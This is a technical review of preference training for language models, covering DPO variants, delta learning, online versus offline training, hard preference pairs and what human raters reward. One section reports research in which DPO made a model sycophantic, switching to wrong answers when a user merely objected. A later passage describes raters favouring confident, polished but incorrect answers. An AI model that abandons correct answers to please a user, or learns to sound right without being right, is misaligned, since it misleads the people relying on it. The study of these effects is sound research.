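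A preference stage can still help a model retrieve facts from earlier training if the answers in each pair differ in facts rather than style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first continued next-token training on synthetic text about a small set of documents. They then built pairs, marking the reference answer to a question as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy. The model's answer was factually correct in about two thirds of the pairs, so training made correct answers less likely because they were longer or worded differently.

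To fix this, they had a judge model check the facts in each rejected answer. Where the answer was correct, they reversed the preference, and they weighted the reversed pairs so that the effects of style cancelled out. Suppose two pairs in five contain a real error and three differ only in style. The two pairs with errors push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs, weighted at two thirds each, push it away with the same strength. This leaves only the signal from the errors. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

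With this change, accuracy rose on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that the model had to answer from memory. More next-token training would have needed a few dozen times as many tokens to produce the same gain. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the improvement to better access to stored knowledge, since both versions of DPO used the same reference answers but only one helped.

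## What makes preference pairs improve maths and code?

Some of the clearest gains in maths and code from preference pairs come from experiments in which no person compared the answers. Some of these experiments used a fixed rule that ranked the larger model's answer above the smaller model's, and others used an answer key to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The models that wrote the answers may still have learned from human ratings earlier in their training.

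### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues propose that preference training on a pair of answers can improve a model even when both are worse than its own and imitating them should make it worse, as long as one is better than the other. They call this the delta learning hypothesis. If $\mu(x,y)$ is the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ where the preferred answer $y_w$ is no better than what the model already writes, so imitating it doesn't help, but preference training on the pair still lifts the model above the quality of $y_w$.

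A pilot experiment used UltraFeedback without the answers from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. SFT on the remaining preferred answers cut Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In a stricter test, the 8B model wrote the preferred answers itself and the 3B model wrote the rejected ones, so no preferred answer was better than what the 8B model could already produce. DPO raised the average to 64.3 and both maths scores by half a point, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. The effect is in the predicted direction but small.

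The gains were much larger in the Tülu 3 experiment, where the pairs came from two small models of the same family. The table compares the student's maths scores after DPO with those of the model that wrote the preferred answers.

| Preferred over rejected | Preferred writer's GSM8K | Student's GSM8K | Preferred writer's MATH | Student's MATH | Student's average, 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
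| None (SFT model) | – | 76.0 | – | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 39.6 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | – | 84.2 | – | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The GSM8K results support the hypothesis well. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores ten points lower on GSM8K than the student did before training, yet training the student to prefer its answers raised the student's score by 3.8 points. MATH is weaker evidence because all three models that wrote the preferred answers scored well above the student's 31.2, so the student may simply have learned from better solutions. Code scores hardly changed. With the best pairs, HumanEval fell from 86.2 to 84.4, and HumanEval+, a version with more tests, rose from 79.8 to 81.7.

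*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) compares imitation with preference tuning on the Llama answers. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the student's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 70.3, whereas DPO raised it to 81.5.

The size rule must sometimes label the worse answer as preferred, since a small model occasionally gives a better answer than a larger one. To see how much this mattered, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs. The new labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on the new labels gave a slightly lower MATH score (40.6) and average (62.9) than training on the rule's labels.

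Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5 to measure the gap in answer quality. The student's average score rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers also stopped helping much once they matched the student's own level. However, preferring the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning answers better than its own. The rule also does not suit every student. Five rule-labelled sets left the maths scores of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct almost unchanged on average.

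### Why the difference can be more accurate than either answer

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof about a far simpler model, a logistic regression that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the true one, $\theta^*$. A model with 60% accuracy has $\alpha = 0.31$, and one with 55% has $\alpha = 0.16$.

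Two such teachers label every point, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the labels cancel and the student doesn't change. Averaged over many points, the update is proportional to $u_c - u_r$, where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the directions of the better and worse teacher, scaled to length one. The part of this update that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, even if both are poor.

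The teachers' mistakes also push the student in other directions. Its accuracy rises at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's own cosine and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three directions at right angles to the truth. For a student with 75% accuracy and the two teachers above, the first term is about 0.08. The second term does harm when the difference between the teachers' mistakes lines up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated mistakes are almost at right angles to each other, so this term is usually close to zero and the 75% student improves. It improves only for a while, because long training also builds up the teachers' mistakes.

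The proof shows that a student can improve by learning from two weaker teachers. Its conditions may not hold for language models, which train on similar text and may well share mistakes.

### Imitation against preference in Olmo 3 Think

*Olmo 3* applied the size rule to Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, for prompts covering maths, code, science and general chat. To test whether the rejected answers mattered, the paper compared continued SFT on the preferred answers alone with DPO on the pairs, starting both from the same 7B checkpoint. AIME is a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with test cases.

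| Test | SFT checkpoint | More SFT on the 32B answers | DPO, 32B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Only DPO on the pairs raised the maths and code scores. This differs from the situation in the delta learning hypothesis because Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on these tests, was much stronger than the student. Oddly, imitating the stronger model hurt performance. The developers conjecture that Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than the examples the student had already seen in SFT.

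However, DPO made instruction following worse, lowering scores on both IFEval and IFBench, a newer test of the same kind, by 1.4 to 2.6 points in the released 7B and 32B Think models. RLVR later more than made up the loss.

The developers also tested whether DPO is still worth doing before RLVR. They ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from two versions of the 7B model, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and then DPO.

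| Test | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Using both stages gave the best average. On the two coding tests and AIME 2024, DPO alone did best, and adding RLVR afterwards reversed part of the gain. These scores come from a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the gap between 75.1 and 70.7 on LiveCodeBench is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who picks the highest-scoring SFT model before running DPO may also pick the wrong one. Geng and Lambert recall that one SFT model scored below another but finished far ahead of it after DPO.

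The developers conclude that DPO expanded what the model can reason through, rather than only making it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. They gave the SFT and DPO models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the DPO model was still ahead at 32, having solved problems that the SFT model did not. Its output was also less varied, which would normally reduce the benefit of extra attempts.

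The difference may still be one of degree. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 32 attempts 72% of the time, while one with a 10% chance fails them all only 3% of the time. A rise from 1% to 10% would therefore usually look like a newly solved problem. Thousands of attempts per problem would give a better idea of whether the SFT model could solve it at all.

### Pairs built from correct and incorrect solutions

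An answer key labels solutions more directly than model size does. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B Chat and the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the key. Each pair combined a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't. They trained the model on about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, then repeated the process with fresh solutions from the new model.

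Pang and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% with one round of training on preference pairs, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% with three more. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so the second round's gain did not come only from extra data. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%. It also made the incorrect solutions more likely, presumably because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share most of their text.

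Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs reached just 61.8%. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the correct solution and cuts that of the incorrect one to a tenth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.62, although the model is now less likely to write the correct solution. Pang and colleagues added a term that rewards the correct solution's own probability:

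$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the solution in tokens and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. This change accounts for the difference between 61.8% and 73.1%.

The answer key contains only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right one through faulty reasoning still counts as correct. But the test uses unseen problems scored the same way, so a model that had only learned to sound convincing would not score higher.

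Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used the same kind of pair with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger set of maths problems. They varied how often they copied the updated weights to the model that writes the solutions. In offline DPO they never did this, so the original model wrote all the solutions, while in online DPO they did it after every training step.

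| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

GRPO is the online reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek R1. In these runs, it did no better than DPO once DPO had reasonably fresh solutions, so freshness mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The extra term from Pang and colleagues didn't help, but the probability of the correct solutions didn't fall much anyway.

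Lanchantin and colleagues also ran online DPO on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model choosing the best and worst answers. The score on Arena-Hard, which is scored by a model, rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but MATH500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0. The prompts changed along with the source of the labels, so the reward model may not be the only cause of the fall, but online DPO doesn't improve maths by itself. Training on both kinds of prompt together, each with its own reward, gave 57.3 on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

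### Why training on fresh answers can beat training on fixed pairs

In the maths runs, fresh solutions help because checking each one against the answer key gives new information about the current model's mistakes. Their advantage is harder to explain when the labels come from a reward model trained on the same fixed pairs. That reward model can't contain more information about the raters' preferences than the pairs do, and generating more answers doesn't add judgements from the raters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly perfect optimisation and a policy that can represent every preference the reward model can.

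In practice, the offline and online routes give different results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares them on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same starting model, pairs and DPO loss. For the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the trained 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO. A second pass over the fixed pairs reached 52.2%, while a round of online DPO starting from the offline model reached 59.3%.

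The paper's preferred explanation is that checking is often easier to learn than generating. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors from the product takes many trial divisions. Similarly, judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it avoids the walls and reaches the exit, but to produce one, a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction.

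If the rule for judging answers is simple, a reward model can learn it from fairly few pairs. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under that rule, which excludes most of the policies that fit the pairs. Offline DPO has to find a good policy among all those that fit, using the same limited data. The reward model adds no information to the pairs, but it narrows the search by finding a simple pattern in them.

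Several results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs, and were better at picking a good summary out of many. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that online training works better just because it has more examples.

The evidence is indirect, and GPT-4o judged the summaries, so part of the measured gain could be apparent rather than real. The argument seems to fit maths problems with known answers even better, although the experiments included none. The argument also implies that the advantage of online training should shrink on tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as writing one.

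### Sycophancy as a side effect of the size rule

Training a model to prefer a larger model's answers can pass on the larger model's faults as well as its skills. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, from August 2026, traced this in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which, unlike the related Think model, answers without long reasoning. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and the score was the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

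That share rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and was 33.0% after RLVR. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, the model switched about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The increase therefore came from vaguer objections, which usually didn't make the SFT model change its answer.

Training on only the GPT-judged pairs gave a rate of 21.1%. Training on only the pairs that followed the size rule, with Qwen3 32B's answer preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, gave a rate of 35% or 38% (the paper reports both figures). Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, so it is not a good fix.

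The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. A search of roughly 260,000 pairs found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the preferred answer did not wrongly accept the correction in any of them. A model judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stated view. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most strongly to sycophancy did not reduce it.

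The likely cause is the difference between the models that wrote the answers. On the same test, Qwen3 32B switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6% of the time. DPO's implied reward is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_c(y)/p_r(y)\big)$, which measures how much more typical an answer is of the first model than of the second. Optimising that reward makes the student more like the first model in whatever ways the two writing models differ, including ways that can't be seen in any single pair.

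If this account is right, the student's sycophancy should rise with $\ln(s_c/s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the two writers' sycophancy rates. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of writers, this quantity explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy. Six other preference methods produced sycophancy rates at least as high as DPO's, whereas SFT on the preferred answers produced a rate of 21.3%.

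Tülu 3 8B's original DPO stage, with pairs labelled by GPT-4o, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised it to 27.0%. Which models write the answers therefore matters more than the use of DPO. The researchers suggest choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy, or having a judge select from a large pool of models. In one of their Olmo 3 runs, the preferred answers came from OLMo 2 32B, which is less sycophantic than the 7B model that wrote the rejected ones, and the rate stayed at 11.9%. They did not test these trained models on maths or code, so it is still unclear whether such pairs would keep the gains in reasoning.

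## Do the gains hold on harder tasks?

A task can be harder in three ways. The model may succeed at it less often before training, raters may find it harder to check, or it may lie further from the training data, so that the model has to apply what it learned from one kind of prompt to another.

Tasks are often hard in one of these ways but not in the others. Factoring a large number is hard to do but easy to check. A model can summarise a 300-page contract in seconds, while a rater may need days to find out what the summary left out. A model trained on maths pairs may easily answer a question about French spelling, although nothing in the pairs resembles it. A stronger model helps with tasks that are hard to do, more time or better tools help raters who can't check the answers, and a wider range of prompts helps with tasks that are unlike the training data.

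### Training on easy maths problems

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the training problems came from GSM8K. The models generated the preference pairs without human ratings, and SFT used the reference solutions. Li tested the models on GSM8K, the harder MATH, and three multiple-choice tests of general reasoning. All five tests have answer keys, so Li varied how hard the tasks were to do and how much they differed from the training data, but not how hard they were to check.

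| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | General tests, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B, strict | GSM8K, 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct model) | 31.2 | – | 59.3 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 59.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 59.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 59.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 59.0 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | 59.5 | – | – |

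IPO, KTO and SimPO are related to DPO. IPO uses a squared loss, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO drops the frozen reference model and adjusts for answer length. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst methods differ by 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the general tests. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly within the training distribution. This conclusion is about differences between methods, not how much they improved on the untrained model. On MATH, every method would have gained about 7 points if the untrained model scored 20, but almost nothing if it scored 27.

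Li doesn't report the untrained model's score on MATH. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 55.2 for the same 1.5B model, about twice what any of Li's trained models reached, but the scores aren't comparable because the two test procedures clearly differ a great deal. On GSM8K, Qwen's developers measured 73.2 where Li measured 31.2. The gain on MATH could therefore be positive, zero or negative. Running the untrained model through Li's own test would settle it, and each MATH evaluation took about half an hour at this model size.

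The ranking of the methods on MATH also means little. With 5,000 problems and a success rate of 27%, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods. I would call the MATH results a five-way tie, although Li describes SimPO as rising from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH.

For the general tests, Li does give the untrained score, and training changed it by 0.3 points at most. These tests aren't obviously harder for the model than GSM8K, but they are very different from it. Being different from the training data is therefore enough to make the gain disappear. MATH is both harder than GSM8K and less similar to the training data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether difficulty has a separate effect.

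It is also uncertain how far MATH is from the model's training data. Qwen's developers had already trained the Instruct models with DPO on about 150,000 pairs, which covered maths, code and other tasks with checkable answers, and then with online reinforcement learning. Li's "untrained" model had therefore already received much of the kind of training being studied. Its earlier training data may also have included some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the model still produced the right answer 11.9% of the time. Some of those answers may be guessable, and Qwen's developers did filter their training data for near-copies of test questions. Even so, MATH may be closer to what the model had already learned than to Li's GSM8K pairs.

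### How much of the gain is formatting

Whether training helped or hurt the 3B model depends on the scoring rule. Strict scoring accepts a number only if the model presents it in the expected format, while lenient scoring looks for a number anywhere in the output. Before training, the model scored 10.7% on strict scoring and 62.9% on lenient scoring. In the runs that Li scored both ways, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%, and DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the lenient score to 42.9%.

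Under strict scoring, the ranking of the methods reverses between 1.5B and 7B. SimPO goes from last to first, and SFT falls from the best of the methods that use fixed data to the worst. SFT beats DPO at 1.5B and loses to it at 7B under both strict and lenient scoring, so that part of the reversal looks sound. SimPO's rise to first looks doubtful because lenient scoring puts it fourth of five at 7B, with DPO first. SimPO's lenient score is lower than its strict one, presumably because the lenient rule sometimes picks the wrong number.

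Li's results at 1.5B parameters suggest a similar problem. The best trained model of that size scored 58.0% on GSM8K, well below the 73.2% that Qwen's developers measured before any of this training. Li's prompts and scoring evidently missed much of what the starting model could do, and training may have recovered some of that ability without adding new ability.

Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5B parameters, five times each, and found none significantly better than the original. But the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference, because the best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and still failed the corrected significance test.

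These results all come from a single-author preprint on one family of small models. I read them as evidence that gains from GSM8K training don't carry over to unrelated tests, and that the ranking of methods at one model size is a poor guide to the ranking at another. They don't show that preference training stops working on harder problems.

### When the training pairs include hard problems

With broader training data, the gain in points can be larger on a harder test. For Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs covered many subjects, DPO added 8.1 points on GSM8K and 10.5 on MATH, the harder of the two. But the model made far more errors on MATH before DPO, which removed only 15% of them, compared with 34% on GSM8K. Whether the gain holds therefore depends on whether we measure it in points or as the share of errors removed.

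Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found gains only on the harder tests. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, GLM4-9B, with PPO on a mixture of chat, maths and code. The score on MATH rose from 48.2 to 51.4, and on LiveCodeBench from 21.0 to 24. The score on GSM8K stayed at about 85, where the model had little left to learn. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 27.8 to 30.1, but the test has only a few hundred questions, so the rise may be noise. The reward model had learned from correctness labels for maths and code as well as from preferences. The results therefore show that training against a learned reward can help with hard problems, but they don't show that people's preferences alone would be enough.

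Difficulty does directly limit preference training when pairs are built from an answer key, because the model has to solve a problem at least once to produce a pair. If it makes 30 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly produce both a right and a wrong solution to a problem it solves 30% of the time. It will produce a right solution for only about a quarter of the problems it solves 1% of the time, and for about 3% of those it solves 0.1% of the time. The hardest problems, where the model most needs to improve, therefore drop out of the training data. Pairs made by preferring a larger model's answers avoid this limit, which may be part of why they raised Olmo 3 Think's scores on competition problems.

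### Should hard pairs stay in the training data?

A pair of answers can be difficult to rank even if the question is easy. Two groups have studied how such pairs affect training, and their findings appear to conflict.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, defined a pair's difficulty by how badly a trained model predicts its preference label. They split a dataset in half, ran DPO on one half, and measured the loss on each pair in the other half. They then swapped the halves and did the same, using three random splits in all, and averaged the results. A loss above 0.69 means the trained model puts the pair in the wrong order. Models from several families learned the pairs in much the same order, so this kind of difficulty isn't specific to one training run.

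Gao and colleagues then trained only on the easier half of UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% with DPO on the full dataset to 27.1% for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. The best amount to discard depended on the size of the model. On a smaller dataset, the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 did best with the easiest 64% of pairs and the 14B version with the easiest 81%. They conclude that hard pairs exceed the capacity of small models.

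Wrong labels are the obvious alternative explanation. To test it, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance didn't recover. I don't find this convincing, because if 40% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. The test rules out that most of the hard labels are wrong, but a large minority could be, and many of the rest could be random.

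Removing difficult pairs can also strengthen a bias towards longer answers. If raters usually preferred the longer answer, a model trained on their choices will predict that the longer answer wins, so pairs in which raters chose the shorter one will look difficult and be removed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two answers. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap of less than one point. When they ran DPO on 5,000 pairs with large, medium or small gaps, the small-gap pairs gave the worst results. So both groups agree that DPO on hard pairs does harm, and disagree only about whether to discard those pairs.

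Pang, Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs with a small gap but trained on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the pairs with a clear gap, from easiest to hardest, and then runs SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. SFT doesn't use the rejected answer, so it can't lower the probability of a good answer just because a slightly better one exists. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% with DPO and 14.4% with MixDPO.

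The improvement depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0, so that SFT handled 18,653 pairs, lowered the win rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, the win rate fell to 3.8%, the model's starting rate. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on the Llama model (16.6% against 20.4%) and about the same on Mistral 7B. The abstract's claim of consistent improvement across benchmarks is too strong.

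Their comparison also included the earlier method of discarding hard pairs, which raised the Llama model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.8% to 30.4% but slightly lowered the length-controlled rate, from 9.4% to 8.9%, as we'd expect if most of the benefit came from longer answers. However, they used a different judge model from Gao and colleagues, and people rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

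*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gap in DPO's implied reward, on the grounds that they are the most informative. These are largely the pairs that Gao and colleagues' rule discards, because the loss it uses is a function of the same gap and is high when the gap is small.

I suspect part of the confusion comes from treating all closely rated pairs alike. Two polite replies to a birthday message may get the same rating because they are equally good, and little is lost by dropping the pair. A sound proof and one with a subtle error may also get the same rating because the rater missed the error. That pair would be extremely valuable with the right label. Neither a small rating gap nor a high loss is enough to tell these cases apart, which would require gold labels for the close pairs. Gao and colleagues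 and Pang, Zhu and colleagues also used language models or reward models to judge the outcome, so their results measure approval and don't establish real gains in either direction.

### More pairs and larger reward models

More data could in principle make up for unreliable raters. Suppose a rater judges a correct and a wrong answer separately, prefers the one she accepts, and tosses a coin if she accepts both or neither. With $t$ and $f$ as the shares of correct and wrong answers that she accepts, and $J = t - f$, she labels the pair correctly with probability

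$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

At $J = 0.4$, 70% of labels are right, and at $J = 0.1$, 55% are. The number of pairs needed to detect that correct answers win more often grows as $(1-J^2)/J^2$, so it is about 19 times larger at $J = 0.1$ than at $J = 0.4$. Collecting that many pairs is expensive, though possible. But this calculation holds only if the rater's mistakes are random. If she reliably prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, training on more pairs reinforces that preference in the model.

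More preference data improved reward models in some experiments but not in others. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples. For most datasets and most tasks, more examples didn't improve accuracy. But the paper also cites earlier work in which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples, so the effect probably depends on what the extra examples contain. Hou and colleagues found that more data improved their reward model's ability to pick the best of several answers, and that new prompts helped more than extra answers to the same prompts.

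Returns diminish sooner for the policy. In Hou and colleagues' runs, performance improved quickly at first and then barely moved, although the reward kept rising. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped on most tests, but going from eight to 16 added little, and the score on a chat benchmark fell. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% and then 50% lowered overall performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

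Larger reward models help somewhat. Hou and colleagues found, as Ivison and colleagues had, that a larger reward model is much better at choosing among finished answers, but only part of that advantage carries over to the policy trained with it. Hou and colleagues also trained policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size, and the larger policies gained less. One explanation is that a stronger policy's remaining mistakes are harder for the reward model to detect. But larger policies also start with higher scores and so have less room to improve, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

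None of these studies varies only how hard the answers are to check. An experimenter could do this by keeping the prompts and answers fixed, giving one group of raters two minutes and another group two hours, training a model on each set of labels, and scoring both models against gold labels. Without an experiment like this, we can't tell from the scaling results whether more human ratings would help on the tasks where those ratings are least reliable.

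### Long agent tasks

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests, until it finishes a job. Long jobs can be hard in all three senses at once, because they require many correct steps, a rater would have to read a long record of actions, and ordinary chat data contains few similar examples.

Small gains per step could matter a great deal on long tasks. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake makes it fail, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so the effect should be smaller for them, but it is still a reason to concentrate training on the steps that decide the outcome.

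*SEAlign* (2025) takes this approach to software engineering. The model first imitates complete records of successful jobs. Most of these records look alike, and only a few actions make much difference, so imitation mostly trains the model on routine steps. The second stage runs DPO on pairs of alternative actions at the critical points, training the model to prefer the action with the higher success rate. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) also extends preference training to agents that work over many turns.

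Other projects use reinforcement learning without preference pairs. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs the agent several times on the same task, scores each run with tests, and rewards the runs that beat the group's average. If every run fails, none beats the average, and the method discards the group. Like training on pairs built from an answer key, it therefore can't learn from problems so hard that every run fails. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds rewards from a model that grades the agent's process against a rubric, so a failed run can still provide some information.

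The preferences in *SEAlign* depend on which actions lead to success. A large gain from them would be evidence that learning from pairs works, but it would not show whether people could give useful preferences between two long records of an agent's work.

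## What do raters reward when they cannot check the answer?

A rater who can't check which answer is correct still has to choose one. Suppose a user asks whether a tenant may withhold rent until the landlord fixes the boiler, and the model's two answers contradict each other. Finding the right one could take an afternoon of reading the local statute, and the rater has a few minutes. In that time she can see which answer is longer, smoother, more confidently worded, or more neatly laid out, and which agrees with what she or the user already thinks.

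Using these cues is reasonable when they accompany quality, as they often do in human writing. A lawyer can usually write more about tenancy law, and more confidently, than someone who is guessing. But a language model can produce all of these cues without getting the law right.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different faults lower a rater's overall score. One group of crowd workers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt lowered it much less. Poor grammar had no measurable effect because fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

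Asking people to look for errors didn't fully solve the problem. To test whether crowd workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong or self-contradictory more often. Neither fault depends on the prompt, so their judgment of the facts partly reflected their opinion of the whole answer.

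### Confidence

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that told five models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers checked 1,500 texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of those texts to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals. Its last column shows the minimum share of factual errors that the crowd workers missed, assuming that every error they reported was real and that the researchers' sample was representative.

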